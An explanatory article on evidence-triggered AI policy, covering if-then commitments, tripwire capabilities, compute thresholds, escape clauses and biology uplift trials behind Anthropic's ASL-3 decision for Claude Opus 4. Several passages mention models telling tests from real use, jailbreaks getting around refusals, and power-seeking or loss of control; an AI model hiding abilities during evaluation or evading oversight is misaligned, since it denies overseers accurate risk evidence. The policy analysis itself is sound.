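# Evidence-triggered AI policy: if-then commitments, conditional regulation and transparency-first laws

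## What problem are evidence-triggered proposals meant to solve?

Evidence-triggered AI policy is a family of proposals under which AI developers' duties begin, or grow stricter, only when specified evidence appears. This evidence, called the trigger, might be a test result, an official finding about a model or a report of an accident. For example, a company might have to take extra measures to guard a model against theft only after tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

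Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about virology, whereas a narrow model does one, such as playing chess. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so laws often define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

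The proposals grew out of a disagreement about the risks of future AI systems. Some researchers expect these systems to make catastrophes possible and want rules in place beforehand. Others think such catastrophes are remote or imaginary and that the rules would be costly. Advocates of evidence triggers hope both groups can accept a rule that takes effect only after a specified finding, because neither has to agree with the other's predictions.

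### Claims about systems that do not exist yet

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished established harms from AI from those for which evidence was only gradually emerging. The established harms included scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and privacy violations. The second group included AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

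Loss of control is the clearest example of a dispute that more testing does not resolve. Bengio found broad consensus that the AI of early 2025 lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some called loss of control in that period implausible, some called it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it grave enough to deserve attention. Sceptics and worried experts both expect current models to fail tests of evading human oversight, because the warning is about later models. That warning is an unverifiable risk claim, meaning a claim about harm from AI systems that do not yet exist, which no present observation can settle.

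Extending the trend could settle it only if people agreed on the trend. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that partial evidence supports each view. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the study in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues also warned against treating observed harm as the only evidence that counts, pointing out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

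The comparison is fair, but the prediction about the bomb rests on well-tested physics. Bommasani and colleagues themselves described the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and its evaluation methods as lacking rigour. A carefully reasoned forecast about AI can therefore still lack the well-tested science that makes the forecast about the bomb convincing to an outsider.

Experts who press such claims on officials risk their credibility. Officials have to justify the cost of a rule to legislators, courts and the companies that will pay, so they ask for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects several of these requests, including the objection that there is "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale of mass casualties from advanced models. The experts cannot supply the proof, and often cannot name a test result that would make them withdraw the warning.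 Each time a new model is released without a disaster, the warning looks wrong, even if it was about a later model. And when one distinguished researcher puts the danger decades away and another puts it a few years away, an official has no obvious way to choose between them. This account is an inference from the two sides' positions, and it is harder to establish how much credibility experts have actually lost.

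Claims about AI risk that can't be verified now may become verifiable later, though. In January 2025, AI-enabled hacking was still listed among the risks with emerging evidence. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Once somebody builds the system in question, people can start to check earlier predictions about it. Evidence-triggered policy relies on predictions becoming checkable in this way. It leaves open what officials should do in the meantime, and whether checking will become possible early enough to be useful.

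### The evidence dilemma

The two safety reports call the officials' side of the problem the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio put it in 2025, policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if capabilities leap suddenly.

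Bengio and colleagues kept this structure in 2026 but warned of worse consequences from acting too early. Early measures might be harmful as well as useless, and governments might entrench them. They also traced the dilemma to two causes. First, researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will do from tests before its release. Second, developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal tests, but much of this never reaches the public. Both problems are made worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

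Neither edition recommends a policy. In 2025, however, Bengio pointed to two kinds of arrangement that may reduce the dilemma. In the first, new evidence of risk triggers specific safeguards. In the second, a developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the first lets development continue until someone finds a sign of danger.

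*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks), rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, but accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities those risks require. Deferral depends on safety research accelerating in parallel, so that people foresee the deferred risks early enough to respond. Every evidence-triggered design needs some version of that condition.

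### Three designs

An if-then commitment is a pledge or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank: if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The capability in the "if" part is called the tripwire capability. Companies have mostly adopted such commitments voluntarily, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, though a regulator could also enforce them.

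Conditional regulation is law or government policy that imposes duties only after an official finding about a model or its effects. For example, a statute might require strict protection against theft for certain models, but only once a national testing institute certifies that some model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A company's voluntary if-then commitment may use the same condition, but the company usually judges whether its own model has met it, whereas under conditional regulation a public authority decides.

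A transparency-first law requires disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. One example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

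Transparency-first laws fit the label "evidence-triggered" only loosely, because they mostly produce evidence rather than respond to it. A developer has to publish its safety framework whether or not anyone has found its models dangerous. An incident triggers a duty to file a report, but no safeguard follows automatically. Bommasani and colleagues called such measures "evidence-generating policy" and noted, as a reason to start with them, that regulators can learn about a danger without having listed it in advance. They also reported the standard complaint that disclosure alone neither repairs harm nor prevents the next one.

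The designs are still connected because an official finding requires information, most of which the companies hold. A transparency-first law can supply information on which a legislature later bases a conditional duty. If the legislature never enacts that duty, the public is better informed, but safeguards stay the same except where publicity has pushed a company to improve them.

### Triggers, from the earliest to the latest

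The kinds of evidence that could trigger a policy differ a good deal in how early they come and in what an official must believe to act on them, though advocates and critics of these designs often speak of "evidence" as if it were one thing. The list below gives the triggers in the order they usually come, with biological weapons as the example throughout.

| Trigger | What it might look like | Must officials accept a forecast? | Must someone have been hurt? |
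|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecast | Specialists predict that within three years a model will be able to coach an amateur in making a pathogen | Yes | No |
| Compute threshold | A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | In part | No |
| Measured capability | Tests show that an existing model can coach an amateur through the hardest steps | No | No |
| Reported incident | A company discovers that a user obtained working instructions before it closed the account | No | Not necessarily |
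| Observed harm | An attacker who relied on a model releases a pathogen | No | Yes |

A forecast gives the most time, and it is also the unverifiable risk claim itself. Anyone who doubts the forecast will doubt the duty.

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set by the number of computing operations used to train a model. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, so the trigger is early and hard to dispute. But the figure measures the size of a training run, and a legislator who treats it as a sign of danger is relying on a modest forecast that larger runs will tend to produce more dangerous abilities. The link between size and ability has also weakened. Bengio and colleagues observed that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments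 should be ready to replace training compute as the measure, as well as to update the cut-off.

A measured capability comes from a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified, usually dangerous, task. The test can be as simple as a set of questions about biology or as elaborate as a laboratory trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the real work. A rule triggered by a measured capability does not depend on predictions about what engineers will build, because the model already exists, and it can apply before anyone has used the model to cause harm. No other trigger in the table reliably has both advantages. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers acted without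 waiting for an attack, though the tests had not positively shown that the models could give this help.

A capability trigger still requires someone to judge whether the capability, if it appeared, would lead to serious harm. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky called the link between expert-level advice and weapons a hypothesis, and acknowledged that strict control of DNA synthesis might make such weapons infeasible even for a well-advised amateur. The parties to an if-then commitment must therefore agree that a model with the capability would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards, but they need not agree on whether or when such a model will arrive.

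Reported incidents can also provide evidence without anyone being harmed, since a near miss counts as an incident. But a near miss takes some luck, and the model is usually already in use by then. Tests can miss a capability, so an incident sometimes reveals it first. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected until after release.

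Observed harm is the most persuasive trigger for a rule, but it is also the last to arrive. Karnofsky granted that it may be best to notice and react when damage builds up through many small incidents. But when the feared event is a single catastrophe, waiting for observed harm means waiting for the event the rule was supposed to prevent. Acting afterwards may not even stop a repetition, because if a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

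The policy dispute therefore depends largely on what people mean by "evidence". An official who refuses to legislate on a forecast may still accept a measured capability as grounds for acting. But one who insists on observed harm will accept neither, and will regard a capability trigger as speculative even though it relies on a test.

The case for these designs depends on whether they avoid the dispute over unverifiable risks and whether they concede too much. Karnofsky thought an if-then commitment could appeal to both camps, because those who expect the capability soon would expect real safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never would expect to pay for little beyond the tests. But the dispute might shift from whether the danger is coming to where to set the threshold for safeguards and who interprets the test results. The designs may also concede too much, because a rule that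 waits for a capability imposes no duty until that capability exists. Detecting it, deciding on a response and putting safeguards in place all take time, and there may not be enough left by then.

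## How does an if-then commitment work?

In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explained a single if-then commitment step by step. He used an invented example instead of a company's policy so that commercial and legal drafting would not obscure the steps. A developer or regulator names a threat, picks the capability that would make the threat real, and states the safeguards that capability requires. The developer or regulator also leaves a safety margin in the tests, decides in advance what happens if the safeguards are late, and lets outsiders check the results.

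METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had introduced the idea to the public a year earlier. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Karnofsky had worked with it on the design. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he disowned parts of the original design. The 2024 papers are the classic statement of the idea, though later experience changed some of it.

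### From a threat to a tripwire

The threat in Karnofsky's example is an AI model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. Anyone with access to the model would have an expert adviser, so many more people could attempt an attack.

A model has the tripwire capability if it can advise a malicious actor, through conversation, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes the actor as someone with a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives anything above 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance.

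The commitment is harder to measure than its figures make it look. In the ideal experiment, evaluators would recruit people who fit the profile, give half of them the model, and count how many succeeded in making and releasing the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators have to estimate the chance of success from harmless stand-ins, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that does not spread between people. Two careful teams could estimate 5 percent and 15 percent from the same results.

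The baseline is also somewhat unclear. Karnofsky's wording of the tripwire depends on the actor's chance of success with the model's help, but his ideal experiment includes a comparison group with search engines and textbooks but no model. If 9 percent of that group would succeed anyway, a model that raised the figure to 11 percent would cross the tripwire while adding little danger. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reported in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies often ask whether the tests measure any increase in danger over what a Google search already made possible.

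The table lists the main words in the commitment that somebody has to interpret. The last two come from the safeguards, which the next part explains.

| Wording | Karnofsky's guidance | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| "malicious actor" | College education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no deep expertise | Whether to plan for a lone amateur or for a group with some training |
| "substantial chance" | For instance, above 10 percent | How to infer the chance from harmless experiments, and whether to subtract the baseline |
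| "catastrophically damaging" | No fixed figure; the cost of Covid-19 as a reference point | How much damage counts, and which weapons could cause it |
| users "reliably fail" to get the advice | Expert attackers try to get it and fail | How skilled the attackers must be, and how long they should try |
| theft is "highly unlikely" | Published security guidelines as a starting point | Which thieves the developer must be able to stop |

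### The safeguards

If a model has the tripwire capability, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

The two conditions, reliable refusals and secure weights, are each of little use without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be dangerous if stolen, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. The same reasoning gives a case against publishing the weights of such a model. Karnofsky left open whether developers should publish them. He thought some risks might justify tighter security at companies that keep their weights private,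 but not be serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of open models.

Both conditions describe a result and leave the method to the developer. To stop users getting the advice, it might train the model to refuse, have a second AI system screen the requests, or try to remove the knowledge from the model. Karnofsky proposed that a "red team", a group assigned to break the safeguards, should certify them only if it tries and fails. For security, he pointed to guidelines from RAND, an American research organisation, on how much protection a developer needs against different kinds of thief. In mid-2024, Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but the company had not yet decided which safeguards each capability required. Until it did, it would decide the "then" half of its commitment case by case.

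### The buffer

A developer that waited for proof of the tripwire capability would already have the dangerous model on its computers. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, which requires the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. Most tests suit this purpose because they are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions would probably be a poor adviser on weapons. A good score proves little on its own, but it gives the developer a reason to run harder tests or start work on the safeguards.

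Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quoted, the company would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also accounts for improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so the tests should trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the capability would appear.

Suppose the capability would appear at 60 units. The alarm should then sound at any test from 10 units upwards. In the worst case, the company tests just short of 10 units, where no alarm sounds, and next tests just short of 40 units. The alarm sounds at that second test, and training could still grow by half before it reached the danger point, which gives the company some room to continue while it evaluates the model. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the second test would come at nearly 80 units, well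 past the danger point. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the gap between tests.

This calculation works only if ability grows fairly steadily with effective compute and someone has correctly judged how far the alarm is below the tripwire.

### Late safeguards and outside checks

Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer that cannot yet meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause further development as soon as the warning signs appeared. METR had been slightly more lenient about existing models. A developer that could not prevent misuse would withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. One that could not prevent theft would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improved.

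Much of the benefit is supposed to come before any delay happens. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in three years can work backwards from that date and hire the people it needs. According to Painter, managers tend to see model development as essential and safety work as desirable but optional, until they realise that unfinished safety work could hold up the next model. Karnofsky later came to think that the threat of a halt mattered less than this suggests. In his 2026 review, he attributed most of the pressure at Anthropic to everyone there knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it.

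A developer that tests its own product has a commercial interest in finding it harmless, so an if-then commitment also needs outside checks. In 2024, Karnofsky could list only modest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to keeping their boards informed, and both intended to commission outside audits. Anthropic also planned a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. METR had also asked that developers not change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on whether a body of qualified auditors emerged and whether regulation backed the commitments.

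### Choosing the tripwires

The weapons adviser is only one possible tripwire. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which the Carnegie Endowment published that December, Karnofsky observed that companies had announced their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would put society at risk.
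- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

A developer needs an if-then commitment when safeguards are expensive or take years to prepare. It can adopt an inexpensive safeguard as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. Karnofsky's examples of difficult safeguards were near-certain resistance to jailbreaks, strong protection of model weights, and assurance that a model is not seeking power against its developers' wishes.

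His criterion for damage was a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. These figures are based on a cost-benefit rule that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including any benefits society loses when a developer delays or restricts a useful model. For example, safeguards that cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent would reduce expected damage by $1 billion, so they would fail the rule if they caused a delay that cost society $3 billion.

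Nobody has good figures for those probabilities, because there are no statistics on attacks using models that don't exist yet. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates, but no one had published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. Karnofsky accepted that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance would "inevitably play a large role".

The damage also has to stay high after people have had time to respond, which excludes some familiar dangers such as fraud. AI may make fraud much easier, but banks would probably react to early cases by investing in better detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses became catastrophic.

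Karnofsky called the decisive test a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation that developers could in principle run and use within about a year. For the weapons adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but people can design cheaper tests by testing only one of the skills it requires. A model that lacks that skill probably lacks the tripwire capability too. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should therefore assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability and act accordingly.

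He ended up with six candidates:

| Area | Tripwire capability |
|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic weapon |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raising moderately funded state programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts |
| General hacking | Raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services |
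| Software flaws | Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown flaws |
| Persuasion | Dramatically lowering the cost of changing people's votes, views or actions |
| AI research | Doing the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerating AI progress |

Karnofsky acknowledged that the case for some of these is weaker than for others. A model that finds software flaws might do as much good as harm, because defenders can use it to repair them. For persuasion, even the right safeguard is unclear. If only honest campaigners obeyed a restriction, dishonest ones would gain, and Karnofsky thought the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model. Without an agreed response, identifying a worrying capability gives a reason to investigate further but does not yet amount to much of a commitment.

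### From pledges to standards to regulation

Karnofsky saw voluntary pledges as a first stage, and his primer gives a rough timetable for the rest. Over the following one to two years, more companies, governments and civil-society groups might publish if-then commitments, while companies that already had them learned which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal industry standards and third-party audits could become more important after that. He could imagine practices becoming mature enough for formal standards in as little as two years or so, and policymakers could then write regulations based on commitments that had worked. On the fastest timetable, regulation would become feasible around autumn 2026.

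Karnofsky knew that the first pledges were vague and thinly justified. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he compared them to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to learn from its use and improve it. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of an accident because they focus on a limited set of events that could damage a reactor's core. The possible risks from AI are broader and much less well defined, and a mature understanding of them could take decades. Some people wanted to delay AI development until then, and others wanted to delay regulation. Karnofsky thought the possible length of the wait made both positions less reasonable.

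A company can release a policy early and revise it later, but this is harder for governments because each change to a statute may need a new political battle. Karnofsky therefore suggested laws that leave the details open. A legislature might require companies to publish their risk practices and submit to audits, without prescribing the practices. It might fund a public institute that can issue reports but cannot enforce them, and give the institute more powers later if people come to trust it. Or it might give courts general guidance on lawsuits over actual or imminent harm.

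By February 2026, only part of this had happened, in Karnofsky's own assessment. Much of the promising regulation that had passed, or nearly passed, required companies to have a policy of this kind, but governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances.

### The escape clause

If only careful companies stop at a tripwire, careless ones take the lead and the world may become less safe. An escape clause addresses this by letting a developer exceed its own limits when rivals are not observing similar ones.

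The Carnegie Endowment primer includes a short exception that lets a company stop complying if a developer outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky quoted in a note, is much more demanding. The company must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and it must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. While it continues development, it must work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe, and accept responsibility for the decision to proceed.

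The short version would let a company abandon its limits for competitive reasons without claiming that anyone was in danger, whereas METR's version would require it to warn of the danger when it did so. An official who had dismissed forecasts of catastrophe would then hear from the model's developers that the danger was immediate. Painter saw some hope in this, because if several companies admitted that they were breaking limits they would have liked to keep, the public and governments might recognise a race to the bottom and impose the limits on everyone.

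Painter also noted that METR's proposal left much undefined, including what would count as advocating state intervention and how a company should keep the public informed. He thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to break their limits because someone else was doing so.

Karnofsky later raised a more fundamental objection. METR's clause works only if a developer that has passed its limits can show other people that the danger is real. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had underestimated the "grey zone", where a developer can't show that a risk is low but can't convincingly show that it is high either. He now expected companies to spend a long time there. A company in the grey zone can't honestly announce that a catastrophe is imminent, and a more cautious warning might alarm nobody.

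Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits the company to staying in line with those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This reverses the earlier escape clause, which bound a company until its rivals failed to comply. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes measuring added risk relative to one's competitors as unusual, although the nuclear and transport industries already use the idea of added risk in other ways.

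### Limits that Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments for sudden, preventable harms rather than slowly accumulating ones, and they depend on someone anticipating the danger. The most important risks may be ones nobody has listed. He thought the commitments could still help in that case, because a safeguard such as strong protection for model weights is useful against many threats.

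Even for a danger on the list, a developer can probably never rule out that a model has the tripwire capability. A better prompt, more training or a new tool might bring out an ability that testers missed. Karnofsky accepted that people who consider the risks huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. On the other side, nobody can be sure that a given risk outweighs the model's benefits, and some people doubt that weighing them in advance is ever useful.

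Painter warned in early 2025 that it was becoming harder to argue that a model was safe because it was incapable. He expected developers would increasingly have to concede that a model had a dangerous ability and show that they could control it. If he is right, the "if" half of the commitment will matter less over time, and safety will depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards work.

Karnofsky was firmest about the weakness of pledges, which he did not expect to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also pointed out that more developers will acquire a capability as it becomes cheaper, including some that have made no pledges. METR had written in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. In the primer, Karnofsky concluded that AI developers would need stricter rules than they would choose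 for themselves, and probably international coordination.

Karnofsky later narrowed what he thought a company should promise in the meantime. The 2024 formula includes delay whenever the safeguards are not ready. In 2026 he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and that he wished Anthropic's first policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one. He still thought a company might be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but he had very little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

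## Can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

An if-then commitment depends on whether someone can tell that a model has the tripwire capability. This was fairly easy with weak models, because they failed tests much simpler than the feared task. Stronger models pass those tests, so evaluators must then determine whether the ability would help an inexperienced person in a real laboratory.

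### What each substitute loses

In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, the number of novices who made and released a weapon would depend on how good the model's advice was, how well the novices could follow it and every practical obstacle on the way. Evaluators use harmless substitutes instead, each of which leaves out some of those obstacles.

A laboratory trial comes closest. Novices work at a bench for weeks on a harmless stand-in, so clumsy measuring and contaminated cells can set them back as they would an attacker. But the organisers supply the laboratory and materials, and participants don't have to release anything or avoid attracting attention. Paid volunteers may also be less determined than someone planning an attack.

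In a planning trial, participants write down how they would proceed, and experts grade the plans. This takes days instead of weeks, but participants do no lab work, so the trial cannot test tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye.

Tests that use question sets usually do not involve novices. The model answers questions about virology or laboratory methods, and evaluators mark the answers. This is quick and cheap, but a model's correct answers do not show that a novice would have asked the right questions, noticed a wrong answer or carried out a long series of steps in order.

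The Carnegie Endowment primer also described an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by chat. It would show where novices most need help, and evaluators could turn the transcripts into question sets, though the result would not directly measure any existing model. The experiment would also test the threat itself, because if novices who could consult a virologist did no better than those who couldn't, there would be less reason to fear a model that can stand in for one.

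Published results give a rough idea of how much the choice of substitute matters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a laboratory trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives the results of a planning trial, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers novices who answered biology questions on a screen. Researchers call the improvement a model brings "uplift".

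| Type of trial | Novices without a model | Novices with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work: share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Planning: average score, with Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% |
| On-screen questions: share answered correctly | About 5% | Over 17% |

The models helped a great deal with written tasks but did not measurably improve laboratory work. The trials differed in their participants, models and scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of laboratory work, but an official who saw only the last row would get a much more alarming picture than one who saw only the first. Even on written tasks, the help varied. In one long virology exercise, the two groups scored about the same, perhaps because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left little to look up.

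### Why a fail means more than a pass

A poor score on an easy test is evidence that a model lacks the harder, dangerous ability, but a good score does not show whether the model has it. Similarly, someone who cannot read music probably cannot conduct an orchestra, but most people who can read music could not conduct one either.

A poor score suggests that a model is below the threshold only if the test drew out the model's best performance. A model may fail because its developer trained it to refuse, because the evaluator worded the request badly, or because it lacked a tool that an attacker would give it. Evaluators therefore use experienced staff, varied prompts, extra training and added tools to try to get the strongest performance they can. For the trials in the table, Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous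 answers. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes a poor score less reassuring.

A high score can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data and may be repeating remembered answers. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions and answers off the public web.

Until 2025, developers could help rule out a serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology questions. One of the laboratory trial's organisers noted, in a set of lessons published by METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 22 percent. Question sets like these, which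 could never show that a model was dangerous, can no longer show that a leading model is safe.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to act on such evidence in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released every earlier model under the baseline, ASL-2. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and theft, designed for sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that had reached a capability threshold or that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one.

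Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 under the second condition, announcing that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. It reserved the right to relax them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. For its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had concluded that ASL-2 was enough, but warned that models in the near future might need more.

The planning trial produced a result close to Anthropic's threshold. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, gave those with internet access alone an average score of 25 percent, and those with Opus 4 an average of 63 percent. The second score is 2.53 times the first. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times, or a score of 70 percent, so on a literal reading Opus 4 fell short.

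But Anthropic gave the average score of 63 percent a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If that describes the uncertainty in the average, the true score could have been anywhere from 50 to 76 percent, or 2 to 3 times the control group's, a range that includes the threshold. Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and judged that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would stop many attackers, and every participant in the planning trial ran into critical failures. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, reached only 1.7 times the control score, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2.

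In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. He added that more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He did not name the trial and described its results as forthcoming, but it was probably the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues had published six days earlier. One of that trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes Anthropic.

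### What the laboratory trial found

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

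Hong and colleagues set five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors marked the samples without knowing which group had made them.

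Four people with a model and five without one completed all three core tasks. With so few completions, the results are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The organisers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

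Other results suggested that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and the model group took about six days less. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

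Heavier users of the models did no better in the cell-growing task, which weakens the objection that the participants used the models badly. Still, forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have commented on it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them something that written advice did not. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because people will get better at using models and developers will build tools around them.

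### The grey zone

By then, Opus 4 was in the grey zone that Karnofsky had underestimated. The question sets could not show that the risk was low, because the models beat the experts. The laboratory trial could not show it either, because it was too small to rule out a substantial effect and included no skilled attackers. But someone arguing that the risk was high would have to explain why novices with the best models of mid-2025 finished no more often than novices without them.

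Anthropic gave three reasons why it remained uncertain about Opus 4 and its successors: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and evaluators have to test harmless proxies for the dangerous tasks. More testing could narrow the disagreement about tacit knowledge, but a bigger trial would not reveal who will attempt an attack.

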